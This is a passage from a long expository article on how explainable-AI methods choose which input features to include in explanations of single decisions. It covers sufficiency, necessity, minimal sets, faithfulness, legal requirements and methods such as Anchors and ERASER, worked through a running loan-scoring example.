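# What to include in an explanation of an AI decision: selection, sufficiency and irrelevant detail

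## What an explanation of an AI decision can include or leave out

Explainable AI is the study of how to give people reasons for an AI system's decisions, such as rejecting a loan application or flagging a hospital scan. A full explanation is usually too long to read because the system combines many details to reach its output. A usable explanation therefore includes only some of them. Choosing which details to include is called selection, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

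Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a clinician may read an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may read one to find the source of an error. An explanation that includes the wrong details misleads both of them.

In this field, a model is a program that turns an input into an output by a rule, usually one learned from data. The separate pieces of the input are called features. A feature can be a word in a text, a pixel in an image, or a patient's age, an example from *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020). The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, so "this review is positive" and "approve this loan" are both predictions. An explanation answers a why-question about the output. The chapter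 *Human-friendly Explanations* gives the standard example, "Why was my loan rejected?" Some explanations describe a model's behavior in general, but those discussed here concern a single decision.

Even a modest model is too complex to explain in full. For *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built a music recommender and explained its choices on paper to 17 people. The program found artists through the habits of 15 similar listeners, then ran candidate songs through 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on qualities such as tempo and energy. The fullest explanation showed four of the 100 trees. Listing a model's decision for every possible input, instead of explaining how it works, is also impractical. Four yes-or-no facts about an applicant allow 16 combinations, and 30 allow more than a billion. A full account of a large language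 model would be longer still, because the model computes every word from billions of learned numbers.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research in philosophy and psychology, reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many and treat those as the explanation. *Human-friendly Explanations* accordingly recommends giving one to three reasons to lay readers and anyone short of time, but makes exceptions for developers debugging a model and for cases where the law requires every factor.

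### A loan with points to spare

For example, a lender's model might award points for four facts and approve any application that reaches 5 points or more.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| High income | 3 |
| No past default | 2 |
| Steady job | 2 |
| Owns a home | 1 |

The applicant has all four, scores 8 and gets the loan. Anyone can see the whole model and check the sum, but it is still unclear which of the four facts the explanation should include. All of them earned points, but the applicant scored three more than the loan required and so did not need all four.

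### Sufficient and necessary

A set of features is sufficient when fixing those features keeps the output the same, whatever values the others take. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

∀z: f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the actual input and S is the chosen set of features. The expression in brackets is a mixed input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from some other input z. The condition has to hold for every z. High income and no past default together meet this condition, because they give 5 points and the lender would approve even if the applicant had neither job nor home. High income alone does not meet it, because an applicant with nothing else has 3 points.

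A sufficient set stays sufficient when facts are added, so all four facts together are also sufficient, though not all of them are needed. Researchers therefore look for sets without unnecessary facts, using one of two standards. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if no fact can be removed without making it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer facts. No past default, a steady job and a home also add up to exactly 5 points. Removing any one of them would remove the guarantee, so the set is subset-minimal, but it is not smallest, because high income and no past default are sufficient with only two facts. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) notes that a sufficient set is also called an "abductive explanation" or a "prime implicant", and that only some researchers include minimality in the definition.

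A feature is necessary when changing it would change the output. None of the applicant's four facts is necessary by itself. Even without the high income, the largest item on the list, the other three still total 5 points. But without both the high income and the home, the applicant has 4 points and no loan. Bassan and colleagues call such a group of facts a contrastive reason. A group qualifies if at least one change to its features would change the output. This condition is much easier to meet than sufficiency, which requires the output to stay the same under every change to the features outside the set.

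Necessity depends on the applicant as well as on the model. Somebody with a high income, no past default and nothing else scores exactly 5, and for that person both facts are necessary. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) defines a necessary feature as one that belongs to every sufficient set. For single features the two definitions agree, because changing one feature can overturn the decision exactly when no set without that feature can guarantee it. Other definitions are stricter. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), a set counts as necessary only if, without it, the model's average output returns to roughly what it would be with no information about the input.

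### Sound, complete and faithful

Kulesza and colleagues borrowed two more terms from logic. Soundness is how accurately each statement in an explanation describes the model ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the model the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). "Your steady job earned two points" is sound but very incomplete. The table of points and the pass mark together are both sound and complete. "Your age counted in your favor" is unsound because the lender's model does not score age.

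Simplifying an explanation can also make it less sound. In the music study, some participants received an explanation that replaced the 100 trees with a single test of one song feature. The lending equivalent would be "we approve anyone with a high income", which gives the right answer for this applicant but the wrong one for an applicant with a high income and nothing else in their favour.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. If a loan officer says an applicant was approved because of their long relationship with the bank, the explanation may be convincing, but it is unfaithful because the relationship earned no points. With the loan model, one can check this by looking at the table. With a large neural network, nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding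 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a bare list of features is ambiguous. It may mean that the output depends on these features, or that these features are enough to support it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant "high income and owning a home". The lender would have refused without those two facts, so the explanation is correct if it is read as a claim about dependence, but it is false as a claim about sufficiency because the two facts bring only 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that any two of three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that no measure is correct for all purposes and that the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

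*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. For example, an observer who learns that high income and no past default were enough for a loan can correctly predict that the same applicant would still get it without a job. If the explanation is instead "high income and owning a home", and the observer takes those two to be enough, they will wrongly expect approval for some high-income homeowners who have defaulted.

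### Enough for the model and enough for the reader

Researchers use the word "sufficient" in two senses and do not always distinguish them. In the sense defined above, a set of features is sufficient if it determines the model's output. In the everyday sense, an explanation is sufficient if a person can use it for some purpose, such as predicting the model's answers, catching its errors or deciding what to do next.

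Suppose the applicant expects a pay cut and wants to know whether the loan would still be approved. The explanation "High income and no past default guaranteed your loan" is true, and those two facts are sufficient for the model to approve the loan. After the pay cut, the loan would still be approved by the narrowest margin, but the applicant cannot work that out from those two facts.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured a gap of this kind in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* One part of their model picks out a share of the words in a movie review, called a rationale, and another part labels the review positive or negative from those words alone. The rationale is therefore always enough for the model to produce its label. The researchers took 100 reviews that the model had labelled correctly, showed people only the rationales and asked them to guess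 the sentiment of the full review. When the rationale was a tenth of the text, people guessed the model's label 61% of the time, compared with 63% when they saw the same amount of text picked at random. Chance would have scored about 50%, so the rationales told people very little, and no more than random words did. The result comes from one model and one kind of text, but it is enough to show that words can be sufficient for a model without being sufficient for a person.

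The passages that people mark as the grounds for a label can also be insufficient for a model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested whether models could do without the rest of the text, and often they could not. In five of the six datasets, the human selections were less sufficient for the most accurate model, a neural network called RoBERTa, than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler methods.

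Given these results, the fact that a rationale is sufficient for human readers is weak evidence that it is sufficient for a model, and vice versa. Yet some researchers infer one from the other. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), for instance, cites people's accuracy in predicting labels from certain rationales as confirmation that those rationales are sufficient for the task. That may well be true for the tasks in question, but the finding is about readers and doesn't show whether a given model could predict the labels from the same words.

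Courts and regulators mostly judge an explanation by whether it helps the reader understand the decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard, even though the algorithm is a sound and complete account of how the decision was made. According to the legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, published by Mondaq, paragraph 59 of the judgment means that a detailed step-by-step description of the decision is also insufficient.

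American credit rules combine both concerns. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender that denies credit to give all the principal reasons and to take them from the factors it scored. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not define "principal", and it allows lenders more than one method of choosing the reasons. The rule covers denials and other unfavorable decisions, so the applicant with 8 points would not receive a notice of reasons.

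### Five views of what to keep

Most proposals for selecting the content of an explanation follow one of five ideas, or mix them.

- Include what guarantees the decision: a sufficient set, preferably the smallest, that fixes the output no matter what else the input contains.
- Include what is usually enough: a set that preserves the output with a stated probability, because absolute guarantees, as Bassan and colleagues observe, can make explanations excessively large.
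- Include what made the difference: the facts whose change would have led to another outcome, since people who ask why something happened generally want to know, in Miller's account, why it happened instead of something else.
- Include everything the model used: every feature that played a part, as in attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its contribution.
- Include what the reader needs: whatever serves this person's task and fills the gaps in this person's knowledge, a concern that goes back to early expert systems, which were advisory programs built from hand-written rules.

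Some of the disagreement is about purposes, and no experiment will remove it. A regulator looking for discrimination and an applicant hoping for a better result next time have good reason to want different things. Evidence could help settle other questions, such as whether shorter explanations help people understand a model or deprive them of context they need, and whether including a fact that hardly mattered, such as the single point for the home, misleads readers about its weight. Researchers also dispute the scores meant to show whether a selection is sufficient for a model; *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) calls the interpretation of the most common one "opaque". Language models add a newer problem, because many of them write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, and it is not obvious which of its steps contributed to that answer.

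## Include the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision

Researchers in formal explainability want an explanation to list facts about the input that provably guarantee the output, whatever the other features are, and to leave out any fact the guarantee doesn't need. An example is "You have a high income and no past default, and we approve everyone like that."

Explanations that give a sufficient set of facts are appealing partly because a single case can refute them. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove that two decisions with a sufficient set in common must have the same outcome. If the lender tells one applicant that a high income and no past default guaranteed approval, then refuses another applicant with both, its explanation was false. Many popular methods cannot guarantee that the features they select are sufficient, because they estimate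 which features matter from a sample of altered inputs.

A set of features S has to meet two conditions. The first is the sufficiency condition of the previous section. The second rules out padding:

∀i ∈ S, with T = S ∖ {i}, ∃z: f(x_T ; z_T̄) ≠ f(x)

A set of facts is subset-minimal if it guarantees the decision and removing any one fact breaks that guarantee, so that some input sharing the remaining facts gets a different output. Testing the facts one at a time is enough, because if the set still guaranteed the decision without two of its facts, it would also do so without just one of them.

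### One loan, three explanations

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives a simple procedure, often called greedy deletion, for finding a subset-minimal set. It starts with all the features and tries removing each one in turn. If the remaining features still guarantee the output, the removed feature stays out; otherwise it is put back. One pass is enough, because the set only shrinks and a feature that was needed earlier is still needed after others are removed.

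For the lender's model, adding up a set's points shows whether it is sufficient. In the worst case, the facts outside the set add no points, so the set is sufficient if its own points total at least 5. The applicant starts with 8 points, and the set the procedure ends with depends on the order in which it removes facts.

| Step | Home first | Income first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without home: 7 points, remove it | Without income: 5 points, remove it |
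| 2 | Without job: 5 points, remove it | Without no default: 3 points, keep it |
| 3 | Without no default: 3 points, keep it | Without job: 3 points, keep it |
| 4 | Without income: 2 points, keep it | Without home: 4 points, keep it |
| Result | High income, no past default | No past default, steady job, home |

Both results are subset-minimal, but only the two-fact set is as small as possible. Removing home and then the clean credit record leaves another two-fact set, high income and a steady job, which also makes exactly 5 points. The loan therefore has three subset-minimal explanations, and two of them tie for smallest.

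Ignatiev and colleagues met the same problem with networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. When they went through the pixels from top left to bottom right, deletion removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They call the result "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but concede that it may not satisfy some users, since it gives no reasonable hint of why the image got its label. They suggest removing the pixels far from the center first, because the important part of an image usually lies near the middle. This preference is sensible, but it comes from the person running the procedure, and the proof is equally good with either order.

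### Choosing among valid explanations

Darwiche and Hirth join all the subset-minimal sets with "or", rather than choosing one, and call the result the complete reason. For the loan, the complete reason is a high income and no past default, or a high income and a steady job, or no past default, a steady job and a home. They also restrict the word "because" to decisions with exactly one subset-minimal set. The lender could tell an applicant who has only a high income and no past default that it approved the loan because of those two facts. It could not use "because" with any list of facts for the applicant with 8 points, whose approval has more than one such set.

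Their best argument for looking at every set is that doing so can reveal discrimination. They imagine a college that requires good grades and at least one of three other things, which are passing an entrance exam, being male or coming from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Two sets of facts guarantee her place: her grades and exam result, and her grades and hometown. The decision about her is unbiased, since she would have got in from any town. But the second set proves that the college's rule is biased and shows where the bias appears. Among women with good grades who failed the exam, only those from rich hometowns get in.

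Darwiche and Hirth prove this in general. A decision depends on protected features, such as sex or hometown, exactly when every subset-minimal set of facts that guarantees it includes a protected feature. A model is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has such a set that includes a protected feature. If the college told Lisa only about her grades and her exam, its explanation would be true and as small as possible, but it would hide the evidence that the model is biased.

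The complete reason also has drawbacks. For the loan, it shows how the four facts combine but doesn't select among them. The number of sets can also grow exponentially with the number of features. Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing them by first converting the model into a particular kind of logical circuit, from which they can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the circuit's size. In the worst case, however, that circuit is exponentially large. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives evidence that listing all the sets one by one is hard even for a single decision tree.

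### How a verifier replaces the arithmetic

For a neural network, where adding up points won't settle the question, researchers use a verifier, a program that looks for a proof that no input in a given range changes the output. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual design. The verifier calculates limits on how high or low each output score can go across all the permitted inputs. If the winning score stays above the other scores even in the worst case, the proof is complete. The same reasoning works for the loan. With a high income and no past default fixed, the total lies between 5 and 8, and 5 is enough, so there is no need to check the possible applicants one by one.

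For a network, the first limits are often too loose to answer the query. The verifier then picks one of the network's internal units and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit switched on and one with it off. Each case has tighter limits. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case or finds a counterexample, an input that does change the output. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit, and a query can end without an answer.

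Most recent work also limits how far the other features may move. A set is then sufficient within a radius ε if

∀z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x)

where ‖z − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often the largest change to any single feature. Without a limit, someone could use the free pixels around a handwritten 1 to draw a 3, and the explanation would have to fix enough blank background to prevent it. This happened to Ignatiev and colleagues, who set no limit: none of the explanations they show for a 1 follows the shape of the digit exactly, because some of the pixels in them are there only to rule out a 3. A limit keeps explanations shorter and proofs more feasible, but the guarantee then covers only small changes. A loan explanation that holds for changes in income of up to €100 is of little use to someone expecting to lose a job.

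### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

Greedy deletion takes one check per feature, so 20 features take 20 checks. Finding the smallest set can take far more checks, because 20 features have more than a million subsets.

Ignatiev and colleagues search for the smallest sufficient set by testing the smallest candidates first. When a candidate doesn't guarantee the decision, the solver returns a counterexample. The features that changed in the counterexample form a group, and every sufficient set must include at least one of them. The next candidate is a smallest set that includes a feature from every group found so far. These groups are the contrastive reasons of the previous section. In an admissions example from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a failed interview belongs to both sufficient sets, so changing the interview result alone could reverse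 the decision.

In the loan example, high income alone does not guarantee the decision, because the decision changes for someone who has none of the other three facts. Every sufficient set must therefore include at least one of those three: no past default, a steady job or a home. The other single facts fail in the same way, so the search moves on to pairs until it finds one that guarantees the decision, such as high income with no past default. This pair is a smallest sufficient set because no single fact is sufficient.

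In the worst case, such a search still takes an exponential number of checks, and complexity theory suggests that no method will avoid this for neural networks in general. Problems in the class NP, such as sudoku, may be hard to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding a counterexample to a guarantee is in NP, because running the model once shows whether the output changes. Finding the smallest sufficient set belongs to a harder class, Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It requires deciding whether there is a short list of facts for which every possible completion gives the same output. Even checking a proposed list means ruling out every counterexample, which is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

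Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show when finding the smallest sufficient set becomes hard for ensembles, which combine the votes of several simpler models. With a single points table like the lender's, the problem is easy however long the table is, because you can add facts in descending order of points until they reach the pass mark. With five such tables voting on each application, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Even checking whether a given set is sufficient is hard with only two tables.

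Ensembles of decision trees are more manageable. For a fixed number of trees, the time needed to find a subset-minimal set grows polynomially with the size of the trees, although finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise designers who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. All these results describe the worst case as models grow, so they do not rule out finding such sets for a particular model with a dozen features.

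Whether the smallest set is worth computing depends on how much shorter it is than a subset-minimal one. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues tested small networks on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features each. With half an hour per dataset, they could find smallest sets for every case in nine of the datasets. Across those nine, the subset-minimal sets contained about 58% of the features on average and the smallest sets about 53%, an advantage the researchers called questionable. Later work on networks with a simpler structure has found much larger gaps.

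### Faster proofs and simpler networks

De Palma and colleagues speed up the proofs with a program called FaVeX, which tests batches of features together, reuses the case splits from the previous query and looks for the next counterexample close to the last near miss. On a network with 100 internal units that classifies traffic signs, FaVeX took an average of 30 seconds to produce an explanation, compared with 477 seconds for the fastest earlier method. The explanations stayed the same size, at 287 pixels.

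The approach still worked poorly on a larger network of about 230,000 units, even though its designers had trained it specifically to make verification easier. The standard kind of explanation for a handwritten digit took about four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels, averaged over three images. The verifier ran out of time on all 452, so it did not show that any of them were necessary.

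De Palma and colleagues propose a definition that makes such failures visible. When the verifier cannot decide about a pixel, that pixel stays free to vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The resulting explanations took 74 minutes and contained 457 pixels. The verifier had found a counterexample for about 207 of them and left 249 undecided. Separating the two groups is more informative than giving one list, but the explanations still cover more than half the image. The network has 17 million learned numbers, and De Palma and colleagues describe it as small compared with those in many real applications.

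Another approach is to choose a model whose structure makes the search easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks of the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ is a small neural network that looks at one feature, and β₀ is a constant. The lender's table has the same form, with fixed points in place of the small networks. For each feature, a verifier estimates how far the total could fall if that feature alone moved within the permitted region, and it refines the estimates until it can rank the features. The method then frees features in order, starting with those that could lower the total least. The order also mattered in the loan example, where deletion found a smallest set when it began with the home, which is worth one point, but missed it when it began with income, which is worth three. With the features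 ranked, the program can find where to stop freeing them by repeated halving, so a model with 1,000 features needs about ten checks of the full network.

Bassan and colleagues compared this method with greedy deletion on one medical dataset and two credit datasets. They ran deletion twice, once in the order the features were listed and once starting with those the model was least sensitive to.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
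|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On the breast cancer data, a subset-minimal explanation was four times as long as necessary, and a reader could not have known. The new method was slower on HELOC, and on CREDIT removing facts in a good order worked almost as well. Even so, these results make the case for smallest sets look considerably stronger than it did in 2018.

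The same experiments also provide the best evidence for insisting on proof. Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, which took only 5 to 7 seconds per explanation. This gave shorter lists, partly because most of them didn't guarantee the decision. When the researchers checked the lists with a verifier, only 31% of those for CREDIT and 25% of those for HELOC were sufficient.

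Additive networks cannot represent interactions, such as a steady job earning more points when the applicant also has a high income, so they can be less accurate. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing interactions makes finding the smallest set Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. They also offer two ways around this.

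One way is to confine interactions to small groups that do not overlap, and to treat each group much as the additive method treats a single feature. On nine datasets, this gave shorter explanations on average than either version of deletion, and it was faster than both on seven. On the HELOC dataset, its explanations contained 21% of the features and took 710 seconds, compared with 55% and 2,991 seconds for deletion in the listed order. The other way is to use a stricter guarantee, which is easier to compute but can require extra features. This gave the shortest explanations on only four of the nine datasets.

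The breast cancer result looks better than it is. Explanations from non-overlapping groups contained 1.6% of the features on average, which is less than one feature, so some of them must have been empty. An empty explanation is correct under the definition when no change within the permitted region could alter the prediction. A doctor could learn from it that the prediction is stable, but not which features it depends on.

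### Long lists and impossible applicants

The most obvious objection to the formal view is that its explanations can be too long. Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations for digit images kept 64% of the pixels on average, and few people would call a list of 500 pixels an explanation.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that these explanations are long partly because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether somebody earns at least $50,000. For one man, the only subset-minimal explanation lists education, occupation, being married and being a husband. Marital status is included because the guarantee also has to cover husbands who are not married.

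Yu and colleagues shorten explanations by adding background knowledge to the proof. A program searches the training data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if husband, then married", and the guarantee then has to cover only inputs that obey those rules. Marital status drops out of the explanation, leaving three facts. They also report which rules each explanation relied on, so that readers can examine any they doubt.

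In the loan example, suppose that everyone with a high income in the lender's records also has a steady job. If we treat this pattern as a rule, the explanation shrinks from two facts to one. High income alone guarantees approval, because it brings 3 points and implies a steady job, which adds 2 more. But an applicant who lives on investments may have a high income and no job, and with nothing else in their favor they would score 3 and be refused. The shorter explanation is only as reliable as the rule, which can fail for the next applicant even if it has no exceptions in past data. Other researchers accept some exceptions and require only that the listed facts preserve the output with high probability.

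## Include enough for the model to reach the same answer in most cases

Researchers who think a guarantee of the same output is too strict want an explanation to list facts that usually lead the model to that output, or that keep its confidence nearly unchanged. They accept some exceptions in return for a shorter list.

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, use a definition that amounts to

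Pr[ f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x) ] ≥ δ

A set of features S is sufficient with probability δ if the model's output stays the same with probability at least δ when the features outside S take random values from a distribution of inputs that share the values in S.

For the loan, suppose that each of the other three facts is true of half of all applicants, independently of the others. An applicant with a high income has 3 points and needs 2 more. A clean credit record or a steady job is enough, but a home alone is not. The chance of having neither a clean record nor a job is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the lender approves with probability ¾. High income alone is therefore sufficient at δ = 0.75, whereas guaranteeing approval takes two facts.

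This probability depends on the population. If 90% of high earners have a steady job, a high income alone leads to approval 95% of the time. If almost none do, the figure falls to about 50%. An applicant who is told "your income is usually enough" therefore also needs to know which applicants "usually" refers to.

Adding a true fact can also make a set less sufficient, unless the set already guarantees the decision. For example, suppose an applicant with a high income and a clean record but no home or steady job gets the loan with exactly 5 points. Income alone preserves that decision 75% of the time, but income and "no steady job" together preserve it only 50% of the time. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a set "super sufficient" if it stays sufficient whichever other facts one adds.

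Accepting exceptions does not make the smallest set easier to find in the worst case. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which most theorists consider much harder than NP. Even finding a set whose size is within a factor of nearly n of the smallest, where n is the number of features, is NP-hard, so practical methods use heuristics.

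### Rules that hold 95% of the time

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explain a model's decisions with if-then rules. For a model that judges reviews, one rule is that if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the model predicts a positive review. To test the rule, they keep those two words and randomly replace others with similar words. The rule's precision is the share of these altered sentences that get the same prediction, and the rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of altered sentences it applies to when any word can be replaced.

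The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered inputs that satisfy it, and take more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and extend each of them in the same way.
5. Of the rules that almost certainly reach 95%, return the one with the highest coverage.

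In the loan example, the empty rule has a precision of 44%, because the lender approves that share of all applicants. Adding high income raises it to 75%. In the next round, adding a clean record or a steady job raises it to 100%, while adding the home leaves it at 75%. If the required precision is 95%, the method therefore returns a pair of facts that also guarantees the loan. If it is 70%, the method could return income alone, which covers twice as many applicants as the pair.

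Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts which loans on the website Lending Club will go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the rule also had to include the size of the loan. They also tested a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested. One of its rules included being male and black, so the researchers said the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

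They also asked 26 students to predict what models would do with new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Some students saw anchors and others saw explanations from LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight. After one explanation of an income model, students with anchors got 100% of their predictions right, compared with 68% for students with LIME. But students with anchors made predictions for only 43% of cases, compared with 89% for students with LIME. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate. The clearest benefit of anchors in this study was that people could tell when an explanation did not apply.

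Anchors become long when the model's confidence is low. The income model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to the facts about him reversed the prediction, and the anchor had to include nine of the twelve facts. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a list of weights may be more useful in such cases.

### Testing on realistic inputs

An anchor's 95% precision is measured on altered inputs that the method generates, which may look nothing like real data. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) tested anchors on more realistic inputs. They trained a separate model to learn which combinations of features occur together and used it to fill in the features that an explanation left out. The anchors preserved the decision only 66% of the time for a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s, but 98% of the time on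 census data, which has few features per person. The stated precision can therefore be far too high for images.

Wang and colleagues choose features in a different way. They set a maximum number of features, k, and look for the set that gives the highest average score:

maximize E[ f(x_S ; z_S̄) ], with |S| ≤ k

Here f is the model's score for its decision, such as a probability, and E is the average over realistic values of the missing features. As in Anchors, the search adds one feature at a time and keeps several candidates. If two sets have the same average score, it selects the one that is more common in the data.

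They use the average score partly because it is easier to compute for some types of model and partly because it shows how confident the model is. In the loan example, high income alone gives an average of 5.5 points, of which 2.5 come from the other three facts, which are worth 5 points together. Adding the home raises the average to 6 but leaves the chance of approval at 75%. Adding a clean record instead raises the average to 6.5 and the chance of approval to 100%, so for k = 2 the method would choose high income with either a clean record or a steady job.

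Wang and colleagues measured how many features an explanation needs to guarantee a model's decision. They checked every combination of features in a census model with 11 features and found that the smallest guaranteed explanations contained 39% of the features on average. Two features, or 18%, were enough to preserve the decision 95% of the time on average, and one feature preserved it 88% of the time. These are averages, so some individual explanations did worse.

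### Keeping the model confident

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) mask each missing feature with a single value, usually that feature's average. They count a set of features as sufficient if the model's confidence stays above a chosen threshold when the rest are masked. Their method masks one feature at a time, choosing the one whose loss reduces confidence least, until none remain. It then restores features in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features are a "sufficient input subset". The method then masks that subset and searches the rest of the input for another, repeating this until what remains no longer supports the decision.

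Filling in averages is quick, but it can make a set of facts look more sufficient than it is. In the loan example, the average applicant has half of each fact and scores 4 points. If we keep only the steady job and fill in averages for the rest, the score is exactly 5, so the job counts as sufficient by itself. Yet only 62.5% of applicants with a steady job would get the loan. The method would return high income, steady job and no past default as three separate explanations.

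Even so, the subsets can reveal real patterns. Carter and colleagues applied the method to 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will attach to a stretch of DNA. The subsets matched known attachment patterns more closely than did explanations from the other methods the team tested.

Another approach is to build a model from two networks, like the one Shen and colleagues tested on movie reviews. The first network selects a rationale, and the second receives only that rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes and tests a 2016 design that trains both networks together, rewarding correct answers and short rationales. Later "pipeline" versions train the selector separately on passages that people have marked.

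We know exactly which words the second network used, so DeYoung and colleagues consider these rationales faithful by construction. But the selector read the full text, and the rationale does not explain why the selector chose those words. It may have worked out the answer first and then picked words that signal that answer to the second network.

Restricting the text sometimes makes the model less accurate. On movie reviews, a network that read the full text scored 0.97 out of 1, while the 2016 design scored about 0.92 and a pipeline built on the same language model scored 0.86. On a fact-checking task, the pipeline did as well as the full-text network. Training can also fail. When the 2016 design was trained without human-marked passages, its rationales had no measurable overlap with the human ones on five of the seven tasks. DeYoung and colleagues attribute two of these five failures to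 the training method.

### Two scores for a rationale

*ERASER* is mainly a benchmark, a shared set of tests for comparing methods. It contains seven collections of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. DeYoung and colleagues also give two scores for checking whether a rationale influenced the model:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Here m is the probability the model gives to its original answer, x is the full text, r is the rationale alone, and x∖r is the text without the rationale. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence is 80% when it sees only the rationale, "a joy from start to finish", and 55% when it sees the review without those words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

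A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, meaning the model loses little confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score. Either score can be negative, because removing words sometimes makes a model more confident. Comprehensiveness is closer to necessity than to completeness in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, because it measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed.

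When a method ranks all the words by importance instead of selecting a passage, DeYoung and colleagues average its sufficiency scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and compare the average with that of a random ranking. On movie reviews, LIME scored 0.09, compared with 0.33 for random words. On the fact-checking task, rankings based on attention, the weights a network gives to different words as it processes text, scored 0.12, the same as random words. These comparisons are informative only if a model's confidence on chopped-up text is meaningful, which other researchers dispute.

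### Networks that output their own explanations

The methods above, apart from the rationale models, search for an explanation after training. They may need thousands of runs of the model for one decision, and the altered inputs they use are unlike anything the model learned from. In 2025, Bassan, Eliav and Gur proposed training a network to produce a sufficient set along with each answer. For an input x, a training step works like this:

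1. The network gives its prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
2. Features whose number is above a threshold form the set S.
3. A program keeps the features in S, replaces the others, and runs the network again on the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce three penalties at once.

The total penalty is

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

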